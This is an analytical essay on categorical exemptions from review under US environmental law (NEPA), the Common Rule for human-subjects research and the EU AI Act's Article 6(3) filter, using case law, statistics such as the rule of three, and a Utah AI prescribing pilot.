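# Categorical exemptions from AI oversight: lessons from environmental and research ethics review

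## What categorical exemptions are and how three systems use them

A categorical exemption is a rule that releases every case in a defined class from full review because the rule-maker has judged the class low-risk in advance. Such rules exist wherever the law requires review before an activity can start and most of the activities are routine. According to examples that the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) gives to small businesses, US federal agencies can often use a categorical exemption to repair a road, maintain a footpath or upgrade equipment.

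Two long-running American systems depend on categorical exemptions, and European AI law has now adopted a version. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they do, fund or permit before they commit to it. Its exemptions are called categorical exclusions. The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) protects people who take part in research, and it has a list of exempt categories. The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, but Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system on the list of high-risk uses as not high-risk if the system meets certain conditions. Each system involves a proponent, the party that wants to go ahead with a project, whether that is an agency, a developer, a researcher or an AI company.

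In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, dates the use of these exclusions to the late 1970s. Congress added them to the statute only in 2023. The council has since withdrawn its 1978 regulations and made the withdrawal final in January 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). The guidance that now covers the same subject is not legally binding. The American exemptions for certain categories of research date from 1981.

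The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their start date at 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses (Annex III) and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). The European filter therefore has no record in practice yet, unlike the American systems, which have been in use for more than forty years.

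### Scope, waivers and lighter review

An activity outside a law's scope needs no exemption. NEPA covers only "major Federal actions", roughly those under substantial federal control, and the Council on Environmental Quality tells agencies not to write exclusions for anything else. Congress can also change that scope. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) gives the example of the Building Chips in America Act, under which certain microchip projects begun before 2025 are not major federal actions. Congress could do this without finding that chip factories are harmless, whereas an agency must make a finding about environmental effects to write an exclusion.

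The term "exclusion" can be confusing because its meaning varies. Under NEPA, an exclusion is an exemption, but US officials revising the Common Rule in the 2010s proposed a set of "exclusions" separate from the existing exemptions. Commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how anyone would document it. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, the officials dropped the idea and instead redefined "human subject" and widened the exempt categories.

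A waiver exempts a single case after someone has reviewed its facts. NEPA's nearest equivalent is the finding of no significant impact, in which an agency studies one project, concludes that it will not do significant harm, and ends its review. A categorical exclusion reaches the same result for a whole class of projects, and the agency does most of the analysis once, in advance.

Lighter review is the hardest of these to distinguish from exemption, partly because official sources use the words differently. The Council on Environmental Quality calls a categorical exclusion "a form of review", and the Congressional Research Service writes that exclusions "are not exemptions from the NEPA process". Yet the 1978 regulations, in a copy held by the Wisconsin Legislature, described excluded actions as "exempt from requirements to prepare an environmental impact statement". These descriptions are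 broadly compatible because the agency skips the analysis of the project's effects but still has to check that the project belongs to the class and that nothing unusual about it makes serious harm likely.

A workable way to tell a light review from a categorical exemption is to look at what someone must decide about the individual case. A light reviewer decides whether the case is acceptable, while someone applying an exemption decides only whether the case belongs to the exempt class and whether anything cancels the exemption. Institutions can blur this line by choosing to review exempt research anyway, which a 1995 letter from HHS, the US health department, allows. The letter's guidance on exempt research is still in effect.

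### The levels of review

NEPA has three levels of review. The lowest is the categorical exclusion, which takes an agency days or weeks, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026). If no exclusion fits, and the effects are either unknown or probably not significant, the agency writes an environmental assessment, for which the statute allows one year. If the assessment ends in a finding of no significant impact, the environmental review is over. If it identifies significant effects, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, for which the limit is two years, or three for extraordinarily complex projects. An agency that expects significant effects from the outset goes straight to the statement.

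For low-carbon energy projects, Zapatka and Landau found that an environmental assessment took a median of 10 months and an environmental impact statement took 33. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to look for an exclusion first, and the Council on Environmental Quality tells them to do so. The Council's search tool covers more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies.

Under the Common Rule, the reviewer is an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves or rejects research on people. In full-board review, the committee meets to discuss the study. In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members review it instead. Studies qualify for expedited review if they pose no more than minimal risk and fall into an officially listed category, as do minor changes to research the board has already approved. According to the HHS letter, expedited reviewers can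 approve a study but cannot reject it, so a doubtful one has to go to the full board. Exempt research, which includes many surveys and interviews, needs neither kind of review, though a few categories require a limited IRB check.

*U-M HRPP Metrics* (2024) reports that social and behavioural studies at the University of Michigan took about 8 days to receive an exempt determination, 18 for expedited approval and 61 for approval by the full board.

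The AI Act has no middle level. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two routes to high-risk status. The first, through Annex I, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second, through Annex III, covers a list of uses such as sorting job applicants. Under either route, the provider has the full set of duties, including risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before sale.

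The Article 6(3) filter applies only to the Annex III route. A provider can use it if the system does not profile people and meets one of four conditions, which mostly describe narrow or preparatory tasks. The provider must then document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties. No official has to review these records before the system goes on sale.

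### How much goes through the exempt route

Categorical exclusions are usually said to make up 95% of NEPA reviews. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported this figure in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) as an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality. GAO also found that agencies do not routinely count their exclusions or environmental assessments. The Congressional Research Service still used the council's estimate in 2025, by then "over 95%".

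Zapatka and Landau had better data, a machine-readable collection of documents from about 60,000 NEPA reviews. Of the roughly 32,000 reviews that concerned energy, 91% were categorical exclusions. The collection is nearly complete for only two agencies, the Department of Energy, where the share was 96%, and the Bureau of Land Management, where it was 87%. The Forest Service gave GAO estimates that showed a lower share. Those estimates covered 14,574 analyses from 2008 to 2012, and the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats reproduce them.

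The research figures come from individual institutions. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (UCCS, 2025) covers the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, a small campus. Michigan publishes separate counts for its behavioural and medical boards. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) covers 822 pandemic studies from eleven self-selected institutions. The table compares these figures with the NEPA estimates, treating environmental assessments and expedited reviews as the middle level.

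| Cases | Exempt | Middle level | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NEPA reviews, 2014 estimate | about 95% | under 5% | under 1% |
| Forest Service, 2008–2012 | about 75% | 20% | 2% |
| Colorado Springs, fiscal 2025 | 61% | 27% | 2% |
| Michigan behavioural board, fiscal 2024 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Michigan medical board, fiscal 2024 | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| COVID-19 studies, spring 2020 | just over 50% | about 25% | 5% |

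The exempt share depends heavily on which studies are counted. The Michigan rows leave out projects that the boards classed as "not regulated", which is again a question of scope. Including them lowers the exempt share to about 65% at the behavioural board and 38% at the medical one. Counting all active studies instead of new ones lowers it further, because clinical trials run for years. In *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, Tsan (2025) found that only 21.9% of active studies at Department of Veterans Affairs research sites were exempt in 2024, up from 6.1% in 2016. Between those years, the revised Common Rule took effect and raised the number of exempt categories from six to eight.

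These percentages don't measure how much activity escapes scrutiny, because a count gives a research grant the same weight as a transmission line. Zapatka and Landau note that many exclusions cover administrative tasks and other small actions. They also warn against reading a high share as a success, since their data show which route an agency took, not whether it was the right one. The Article 6(3) filter has no cases to count yet.

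### Two kinds of error

Exemption rules can lead to two kinds of error: wrongful exemptions, where a case that should have been reviewed is treated as exempt, and needless reviews, where a case that is reviewed could safely have been exempt.

Suppose 1,000 construction projects are proposed in a year and 40 of them would do serious damage. Officials can't identify those 40 in advance, but they know the size of each site, and small sites are usually safer.

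- If they exempt everything under five acres, 700 projects skip review, including 7 of the damaging ones. The other 300 go through review, and 267 of those turn out to be harmless.
- If they lower the limit to two acres, only 400 projects skip review, including 2 of the damaging ones. Now 600 go through review, and 562 are harmless.

The stricter limit prevents 5 wrongful exemptions and adds 295 needless reviews, or 59 for each bad project caught. Raising the limit again reverses both effects. If officials look only at acreage, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. They also cannot tell from acreage whether catching one bad project justifies 59 needless reviews, because that depends on how burdensome a review is and how bad the damage would be.

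Better information can reduce the trade-off between wrongful exemptions and needless reviews. Suppose 40 of the projects under five acres are in wetlands, including 5 of the 7 damaging ones. Officials could keep the five-acre limit and send only the wetland projects to review. Wrongful exemptions would again fall to 2, but needless reviews would rise only from 267 to 302. This is the reason to add an override, a condition that returns an unusual project to review even though it fits the exempt class.

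Needless reviews and wrongful exemptions both do harm, but needless reviews are easier to notice. A needless review has a proponent who is waiting for it and often paying for it. GAO found that the Department of Energy's median contractor cost for an environmental impact statement was $1.4 million between 2003 and 2012. In research, *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that the exempt category fits the vast majority of social and behavioural studies, and that institutions cause delay by underusing it. A wrongful exemption produces no study of the project's effects, so evidence of the mistake may never exist. Any such system is therefore likely to face pressure to widen exemptions, whichever error is more common.

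### Where the comparison is weak

NEPA binds public agencies. It affects a private developer only when a project needs federal land, money or permission, and most solar projects need none of these. Zapatka and Landau estimate that about 95% of installed US solar capacity is on private land. The agency that applies an exclusion has usually also written it, and it answers to Congress and the courts. The agency may have a strong interest in a project going ahead, but it isn't the one selling it.

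An IRB is typically part of the institution whose research it reviews. All of the accredited academic organisations in figures from AAHRPP (2022), which accredits research-protection programmes, had internal boards. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the university wants the grant. But the board is separate from the investigator and can refuse approval. Institutions also cannot create their own exempt categories, according to the HHS letter.

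The AI Act mostly binds private firms, and under Article 6(3) the firm that wants to sell a system decides whether the filter applies. Lawmakers wrote the conditions, so the firm cannot add to them, but it can read them generously and gains commercially if it does. Lessons from NEPA about careful agency staff may therefore apply poorly to the AI Act, while lessons about motivated readings of a category probably apply more strongly.

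"Full review" also means something different in each law. An IRB can stop a study. NEPA requires an agency to examine the harm a project would do, but the agency may then go ahead anyway. Under the AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most Annex III uses, and outside assessors are involved only for biometric systems. In most cases, then, a provider that wrongly uses the filter escapes a demanding set of duties and a self-assessment, but would not have faced an outside inspection anyway. A single mistake can also have wider effects under the AI Act than under NEPA. An agency that wrongly excludes a road repair has misjudged one road, whereas a provider can sell a wrongly filtered hiring tool to thousands of employers.

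## Showing that a category is low-risk before exempting it

Anyone who writes a categorical exemption is making a forecast about projects that nobody has proposed yet, and needs evidence for it beforehand.

In its April 2026 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality sets out three steps for a federal agency that wants a new categorical exclusion. The agency first writes a substantiation record, which presents the evidence that this category of actions normally has no significant effects. It then consults the council, a step that typically takes 30 days. Finally, it announces the exclusion in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and tells the public where to find the record. The agency may ask for public comments, but NEPA doesn't require it to.

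The record can be short if the actions obviously do little harm. The council expects a longer record if the actions are harmless only because of precautions, and the agency then has to write those precautions into the exclusion.

### Four kinds of evidence

Agencies most commonly start by collecting their past environmental assessments of similar projects and checking how many ended in a finding of no significant impact. If the exceptions have something in common, the agency can word the exclusion so that it doesn't cover such projects. But an assessment is itself a prediction. Fifty favourable assessments show that officials repeatedly expected no serious harm, and only later monitoring can show whether they were right. The council considers monitoring data useful where it exists, but points out that Congress did not require agencies to collect any.

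An agency can also point to another agency's exclusion for similar actions. It must explain the similarity, and either copy the other agency's limits or say why it doesn't need them. Since 2023 it has had the even quicker option of adopting that exclusion unchanged. To do so, it consults the agency that wrote the exclusion, tells the public and documents the adoption. It can keep using the exclusion even after the original agency withdraws it, provided the rationale still holds. Borrowing an exclusion saves work but adds no evidence, so if ten agencies adopt the same one, all ten depend on the same record.

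The other two kinds of evidence are the experience of experts, on the agency's staff or outside it, and published data or peer-reviewed research. An agency that relies on experts should describe their experience and how they reached their conclusion.

All this evidence is meant to show that the actions "normally" have no significant effects. Congress added the word "normally" to NEPA in 2023, and the council reads it as "considerably more often than not". That standard is loose and sets no percentage. An agency could argue that a category qualifies even if one action in five does significant damage, and rely on the override for extraordinary circumstances to catch those actions.

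### How the 2010 guidance differed

The council's previous guidance, from 2010, rested on its 1978 regulations, which defined an exclusion as a category of actions that "do not individually or cumulatively have a significant effect". An agency therefore had to consider the combined effects of many small projects. Neither the 2023 definition nor the 2026 guidance mentions cumulative effects. The council says it replaced the 2010 guidance because of the new statute and the withdrawal of its regulations.

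The 2010 guidance accepted much the same evidence but put more weight on what happened after a project went ahead. It encouraged agencies to monitor completed projects and suggested demonstration projects, in which an agency assesses a trial example, carries it out and measures the effects before deciding whether to exempt the whole category. The 2026 guidance has no equivalent.

Outsiders also had more chance to find mistakes under the old rules. An agency published its proposal and evidence, took public comments, and went back to the council, which reviewed how the agency had dealt with the comments. Testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee in 2007 describes a formal finding by the council that the exclusion conformed to the law. Now the council only tells the agency in writing that the consultation is over.

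### What a substantiation record looks like

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, wanted exclusions that suited its new work running semiconductor programmes, for which Congress had given its parent department $50 billion. Its *Record of Substantiation of Proposed New National Environmental Policy Act Categorical Exclusions*, drafted under the old rules, defends 18 of them.

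NIST gives more justification for riskier categories, as the council recommends. It devotes about one page to an exclusion for publishing scientific results and about five to one for laboratory research. Its exclusion for new buildings covers only those that are on previously disturbed ground, take up no more than one acre, and need no extra infrastructure. NIST also applies the borrowing method by considering the conditions that the Department of Energy attaches to its own classes of exempt action. Staff would have to document each use of eight of the 18 exclusions.

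Some of the proposed exclusions are easy to substantiate because their definitions rule out harmful projects. The laboratory exclusion covers facilities where safeguards "prevent environmental effects", and another covers agreements whose environmental effects are negligible. Whoever applies the laboratory exclusion must then make the difficult judgement of whether a particular laboratory's safeguards work.

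### An exclusion that failed for want of evidence

In 2000, wildfires burned more than 8.4 million acres of the United States, over twice the ten-year average. President Bush responded in August 2002 with the Healthy Forests Initiative. Three weeks later the deputy chief of the Forest Service announced plans for an exclusion for clearing flammable vegetation and asked regional offices for data on past projects, explaining that the agency would "put this information to good use supporting a categorical exclusion". The final exclusion, published in June 2003, allowed thinning on up to 1,000 acres and controlled burning on up to 4,500 acres per project, in national forests across the country.

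The resulting survey covered 2,500 projects on more than 2.5 million acres. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, nevertheless ruled the exclusion unlawful in *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007). The judges objected that the agency had decided on the exclusion before gathering its evidence.

The court also found gaps in the evidence. Twelve of the 2,500 surveyed projects, about 0.5%, had done significant harm, and the government's report didn't explain what was different about them. That rate would easily satisfy "considerably more often than not", but the court reasoned that the agency could not write limits to keep such projects out of the category without knowing what had made them harmful.

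A further 74 projects had caused problems such as temporary erosion or sediment in streams. The report dismissed these effects as local and minor. The court answered that several such projects in one watershed might together cause more serious harm, and that the exclusion didn't limit their number. The Forest Service admitted that it had never analysed the combined effect, although its own figures implied that the exclusion would cover more than 1.2 million acres a year. Crews on most of the surveyed projects had reportedly taken measures to limit the damage, but the exclusion didn't require any.

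Judge Andrew Kleinfeld reluctantly agreed with the result. He thought it common sense that clearing brush near towns would do more good than harm, and he could hardly believe that the category needed years of further study. But in its brief, the government cited nothing in the record that supported this view. A plausible category can therefore fail in court if the agency hasn't shown that it is safe.

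The court told the trial judge to bar the Forest Service from using the exclusion until it had properly assessed the effects, but allowed projects approved before the lawsuit to continue. The ruling on cumulative effects relied on the 1978 regulations, so it probably carries less weight now. The more general requirement that an agency give a reasoned explanation based on evidence comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and still applies.

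### Whether creating a category needs its own review

The Sierra Club had also argued that a nationwide exclusion is itself a major federal action, and that the Forest Service should have written an environmental assessment of it. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, following the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Heartwood, Inc. v. United States Forest Service* (2000). An environmental coalition had made the same argument in that case about exclusions for timber harvests, and the Seventh Circuit held that an exclusion is a procedure for sorting future projects and doesn't authorise any logging. The trial judge in *Heartwood* had thought it pointless to assess a type of project with no particular location.

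The coalition lost that argument but won on another. The Forest Service had justified its new procedures by citing "experience and environmental analysis", but the trial court struck down the timber exclusion, partly because the agency hadn't supported its claim that harvests of that size would have no cumulative effects. Under the two cases, an agency can create a category without a formal environmental review if it has evidence that the category is low-risk.

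Courts differ in how closely they examine that evidence. The Tenth Circuit (2006) upheld a Forest Service exclusion for salvaging dead and dying trees. According to the Ninth Circuit, the Tenth Circuit required challengers to show that the exclusion would be invalid in every possible circumstance.

### How broad the categories should be

Supporters of broader categories argue that if an agency has assessed the same kind of project dozens of times and never found a significant effect, one more assessment will probably take months and reveal nothing. The Council on Environmental Quality encourages agencies to search their old assessments for new exclusions, and its *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* promotes a "CE-first" approach. In it, the council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, argues that permitting a critical project should never take longer than building it. Judge Kleinfeld's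 opinion contains what may be a stronger argument, that delay can itself harm the environment, as when a forest burns while officials study whether to thin it.

Critics reply that many of these projects were harmless because someone assessed them. In a complaint against the Forest Service, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2021) points out that agencies often change a project or commit to precautions during an assessment to avoid significant effects. An agency that drops the assessment may lose those improvements. The complaint adds that the public no longer sees an analysis of the particular site. In 2007, a witness before the House Natural Resources Committee accused some agencies of "Flying Blind" by declaring whole categories harmless without seriously examining them.

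The council's partial answer is that if a past finding of no significant impact depended on a precaution, such as working only at a certain time of year, the exclusion should include the same restriction. This covers the precautions that officials wrote down, but it can't preserve improvements that planners made early on because they knew an assessment was coming. A long run of favourable assessments is therefore good evidence that a project is safe with review, but weaker evidence that it would be safe without it.

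### Rare but severe harm

A test based on how often harm occurs doesn't measure how bad the harm is. Suppose two categories each have 10,000 projects a year. In the first, one project in ten causes $20,000 of damage, or $20 million a year in total. In the second, one project in 10,000 causes a $5 billion disaster. The second category looks far safer by frequency because 99.99% of its projects are harmless, but it does 250 times as much damage on average.

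An override can help only if reviewers can see some sign of the danger before a project starts. The well behind the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill went ahead under a categorical exclusion. If a project in a category could cause a disaster like this, a rule-maker needs to know the worst plausible outcome as well as the usual one, and needs much more evidence before concluding that the worst outcome is rare enough to exempt the category.

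Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much. Suppose each case has the same probability *p* of causing harm. The chance of getting through *n* cases without any harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures.

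*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has had a disaster yet. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

The table shows how much evidence of safety a clean record provides. Its last column gives the chance that an activity that harms one person in 1,000 would have such a record by luck.

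| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost zero |

### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system offers only topical treatments, chooses from pre-approved options and doesn't handle severe acne. The pilot is closer to a waiver than to a categorical exemption because it covers one company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants twelve months of relief from certain rules and disclaims any endorsement of the technology. The pilot is still a good case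 for the rule of three because it reduces review as experience accumulates.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews "at least weekly" and then a 10% sample each month. To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

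Suppose, hypothetically, that Nolla reaches both thresholds without a serious adverse event. The upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. At 0.6%, there would be 600 serious events among 100,000 users.

Even these bounds make the AI system look slightly safer than the evidence supports. Physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions before patients receive them, so a clean first stage shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together. To assess the AI alone, the state would have to count the dangerous prescriptions that physicians stopped. Only 400 of the first 500 patients would get prescriptions without prior approval, and 400 clean cases give a bound of 0.75%. The first two stages may also last as little as four and eight weeks, which leaves little time for harms that develop slowly to appear.

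The rule assumes independent events and a constant probability (O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook). AI systems can easily violate both assumptions. An update may suddenly change the failure rate, which would make older cases weak evidence of the current rate. And a system that misreads one type of skin may fail every patient who has it, so results from 500 patients would reveal little about the problem if few of them had that skin type.

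But the true risk is probably far below 3%. Nolla calls acne treatment low-risk and well understood, and dermatologists have decades of experience with it. The rule of three doesn't use this background knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should include it, and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. This is a fair criticism of treating 3% as an estimate. The dermatologists' experience is with the creams and with prescriptions written by people, though. We can learn much less from it about how often an AI system will choose the wrong cream or miss a more serious condition, which is the main thing the pilot has to find out.

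A report of zero incidents is also of little use without the number of cases it covers. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. About three months in, no serious safety incidents had been reported, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That would be weak evidence after 50 renewals and fairly strong evidence after 50,000, if someone was checking for harm.

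### The AI Act's conditions

The European Union had no such record when it wrote the Article 6(3) filter. The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include the filter, which the Parliament and the member states added during negotiations. No provider had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so there were no past assessments to examine for patterns. Lawmakers had to reason from the nature of the tasks, and they assumed that an AI system with a narrow or preparatory role has little influence on the final decision. That assumption is plausible, but nobody had tested it on a sample of real systems.

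Legislatures can exempt a category without first showing that it is low-risk. The US Congress has written some exclusions from environmental review directly into law, including some for oil and gas drilling. The AI Act is unusual in requiring more evidence to change its conditions for exemption than legislators had when they created them.

Under Article 6(6), the Commission may add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of AI systems that are on the high-risk list but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(7) requires it to remove a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that removal is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. Article 6(8) bars any amendment that would lower the overall level of protection, and requires each amendment to be consistent with changes to the high-risk list and take account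 of developments in technology and the market. The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member states can block.

These provisions are stricter than NEPA in one way. An American agency has to show only that harm is unusual in the new category, whereas the Commission must also make sure that overall protection doesn't fall. But they are also vaguer. The Act doesn't define "concrete and reliable", and Article 6(6) refers to the existence of harmless systems without saying how common they must be. Read literally, it might let the Commission justify a new condition with a handful of examples, even if many other systems that met the condition were dangerous. Article 6(8) should prevent this, but only if the Commission also looks for the dangerous systems.

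Evidence for deleting a condition may be harder to get. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. A provider that uses the filter has neither duty, so the systems that could reveal a bad condition produce the least data. Unless the Commission or national authorities look for harm from exempt systems themselves, they will depend largely on complaints, journalists and researchers to learn of it.

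## Setting the wording and limits of a category

Once an agency has evidence that certain activities are low-risk, it has to describe them in words that cover those activities and little else. It can use limits that anyone can check, such as "less than one mile in length", or words that call for judgement, such as "benign". Most exemptions use both.

### Limits in NEPA exclusions

The Council on Environmental Quality tells agencies to write exclusions in plain, unambiguous language that staff, project sponsors and the public can understand, and to state any limits on the size or location of projects. Officials call setting these limits "bounding" an exclusion. The council's examples include "less than .5 square miles" and "in previously disturbed areas", which usually means ground that building or digging has already altered.

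The limits should come from the evidence. Suppose an agency has assessed 40 footpath repairs and found them all harmless because the crews worked between October and February, when no birds were nesting. An exclusion for "footpath repairs of up to one mile" would also exempt repairs in May, and none of those assessments supports doing that. The months therefore need to be in the exclusion itself, because a precaution that appears only in the substantiation record doesn't bind anyone who later uses the exclusion.

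Two of the exclusions that NIST drafted for its semiconductor programmes differ in how precisely they are worded. One sets a one-acre limit on new buildings, which an official can check from a site plan. The other depends on whether a laboratory's safeguards "prevent environmental effects", and two engineers could inspect the same ventilation system and disagree about whether it prevents effects or only reduces them.

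The tight wording is easier to apply, but acreage is a crude guide to harm. A 1.2-acre office on an old car park would need review, while a half-acre building for storing toxic gases might not, unless an override applied. The loose wording directly addresses the danger that something harmful might escape, but it relies heavily on the judgment of the person who applies it, who may work for the agency that wants the laboratory.

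Size limits also apply to one project at a time, which is why the Forest Service's precise acreage limits on thinning and burning didn't satisfy the Ninth Circuit.

The council suggests that experience with an exclusion might later justify removing a cap such as "no more than 20 miles in length". But that experience is weak evidence for removing the cap, because it covers only projects within 20 miles. The agency would learn more from its assessments of longer projects, which still had to go through review.

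### The eight exempt categories

Research has no obvious equivalent of acres or miles, so the Common Rule defines its exempt categories mainly by method, setting and privacy. The table summarises the 2018 version, which federal agencies published in January 2017. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* compares the 2018 wording with the older text.

| | What the category releases | What it mainly turns on |
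|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research on normal teaching practices | An educational setting, and no likely harm to students' learning or teachers' assessments |
| 2 | Tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour | The method, and either identifiability, harm from disclosure or limited IRB review |
| 3 | Benign behavioural interventions with adults who agree in advance | How mild the intervention is, plus the privacy conditions of category 2 |
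| 4 | Reuse of data or biological samples | Where they came from and how the researcher handles identities |
| 5 | Federal studies of public benefit and service programmes | Who conducts, funds or approves the study, and its purpose |
| 6 | Taste tests and similar food studies | Whether the food is free of additives or within official safety levels |
| 7 | Storing identifiable data or samples for later research | Broad consent (permission for future studies) and limited IRB review |
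| 8 | Using identifiable data or samples under broad consent | The scope of the consent, and limited IRB review |

Category 2 covers ordinary surveys. A survey qualifies if the researcher records the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, or if disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, employability, educational advancement or reputation. A survey that meets neither condition can still be exempt if it passes limited IRB review.

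These conditions all concern privacy. HHS explains that people are familiar with surveys and can refuse to answer, so the main remaining danger is that their answers will be disclosed. Some people had warned that the questions themselves could cause psychological harm. The agencies agreed this was possible but thought it too rare to justify another condition, so they knowingly accepted that a few studies would be wrongly exempted.

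The category is stricter about method. A study that gives students a test can qualify, but one that first assigns them at random to quiet or noisy rooms cannot, because the noise is an intervention. Adding a cheek swab to a questionnaire study also disqualifies it.

Category 1 depends on a much looser term, "established or commonly accepted educational settings". An advisory committee to HHS found that IRBs apply it almost anywhere people go to learn, and the committee's own examples include football practice and Scout meetings. The Johns Hopkins IRB used the category in 2022 for research on a group that educates and supports community health workers, according to *Supporting the Community's Health Advocates*. The committee suspected that the drafters meant only schools and colleges, where a separate federal law protects student records. That would explain why category 1 has no privacy conditions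 of its own. But the committee knew of no well-documented problems from the broad reading, which is some evidence that a loose term can work if the activity is mild enough.

### Limited IRB review

Limited IRB review is a condition of some exemptions. The IRB's chair or a delegate checks whether the researcher has adequate plans to protect participants' privacy and keep their data confidential. The reviewer might consider who will receive the data, how long the researcher will keep it and what would happen if someone stole it. The reviewer does not have to apply the Common Rule's other approval criteria.

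This check is partly a light review, because someone has to judge each study's safeguards. It allows the rule to exempt a survey about drug use that records respondents' names. Such a survey previously needed at least expedited review.

The rule doesn't define "adequate". *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* describes how a reviewer might reasonably handle a survey that records names. If the protocol explains the safeguards well, the reviewer can exempt the study. If it doesn't, the reviewer can ask for more detail and then exempt the study, or move it to expedited review. The same incomplete protocol could therefore be exempted at one university and sent to expedited review at another.

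### Benign behavioural interventions

Category 3 covers experiments that do something mild to people and record how they respond. Researchers can collect data only through spoken or written answers or audiovisual recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a "significant adverse lasting impact", and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in noisy conditions.

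Most commenters supported the proposal, but most also wanted guidance. The Federal Register (2017) records a university's complaint that "benign intervention" left "too much room for different interpretations". Another commenter asked how long an effect must continue to count as lasting. The agencies added "behavioral" to rule out medical procedures. They conceded that "some cases will be debatable", but argued that many studies would plainly fit.

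One university feared that category 3 would exempt studies like Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks, or the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. The agencies replied that neither would qualify, because the investigators had reason to think that some participants would find the experiments offensive or embarrassing. The agencies are probably right, but their answer depends on what the investigators should have foreseen. Other conditions are easier to apply and exclude both experiments. Milgram misled his volunteers, and category 3 bars deception about a study's nature or purpose unless participants agree beforehand to being misled. The category also requires interventions to be brief, and the Stanford experiment was supposed to last two weeks.

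In advice published by HHS (2017), the same advisory committee turned some of the judgement words into tests. It read "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day, and applied the category to nine imaginary studies:

- An hour of memory-training exercises qualifies even with four hours of assessments around it, because only the exercises count as the intervention.
- Playing music in nursing-home rooms every night for two weeks doesn't qualify. The committee considered the music "fundamentally benign" but not brief.
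- A simulated dating app that ends in rejection for every student doesn't qualify, because many of them would probably feel humiliated.
- A study that counts people's steps with a Fitbit doesn't qualify, because a device collects the data.

By the committee's own reasoning, the music study did not need review. A researcher could avoid review by playing the music for a single evening, but this would make the study less informative and hardly any safer. The category also needs terms that call for judgement, because no limit on duration would send the dating study to review.

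### Secondary use of data

Category 4 covers research that reuses information or biological samples from some other activity, such as medical treatment. A study qualifies in any of four situations:

- The data or samples are publicly available, even if the public has to pay for them.
- The researcher records the information without readily identifiable details, and doesn't contact the people or try to re-identify them.
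- HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, governs the researcher's use of the information.
- A federal agency, or someone working for it, reuses government data under certain privacy statutes.

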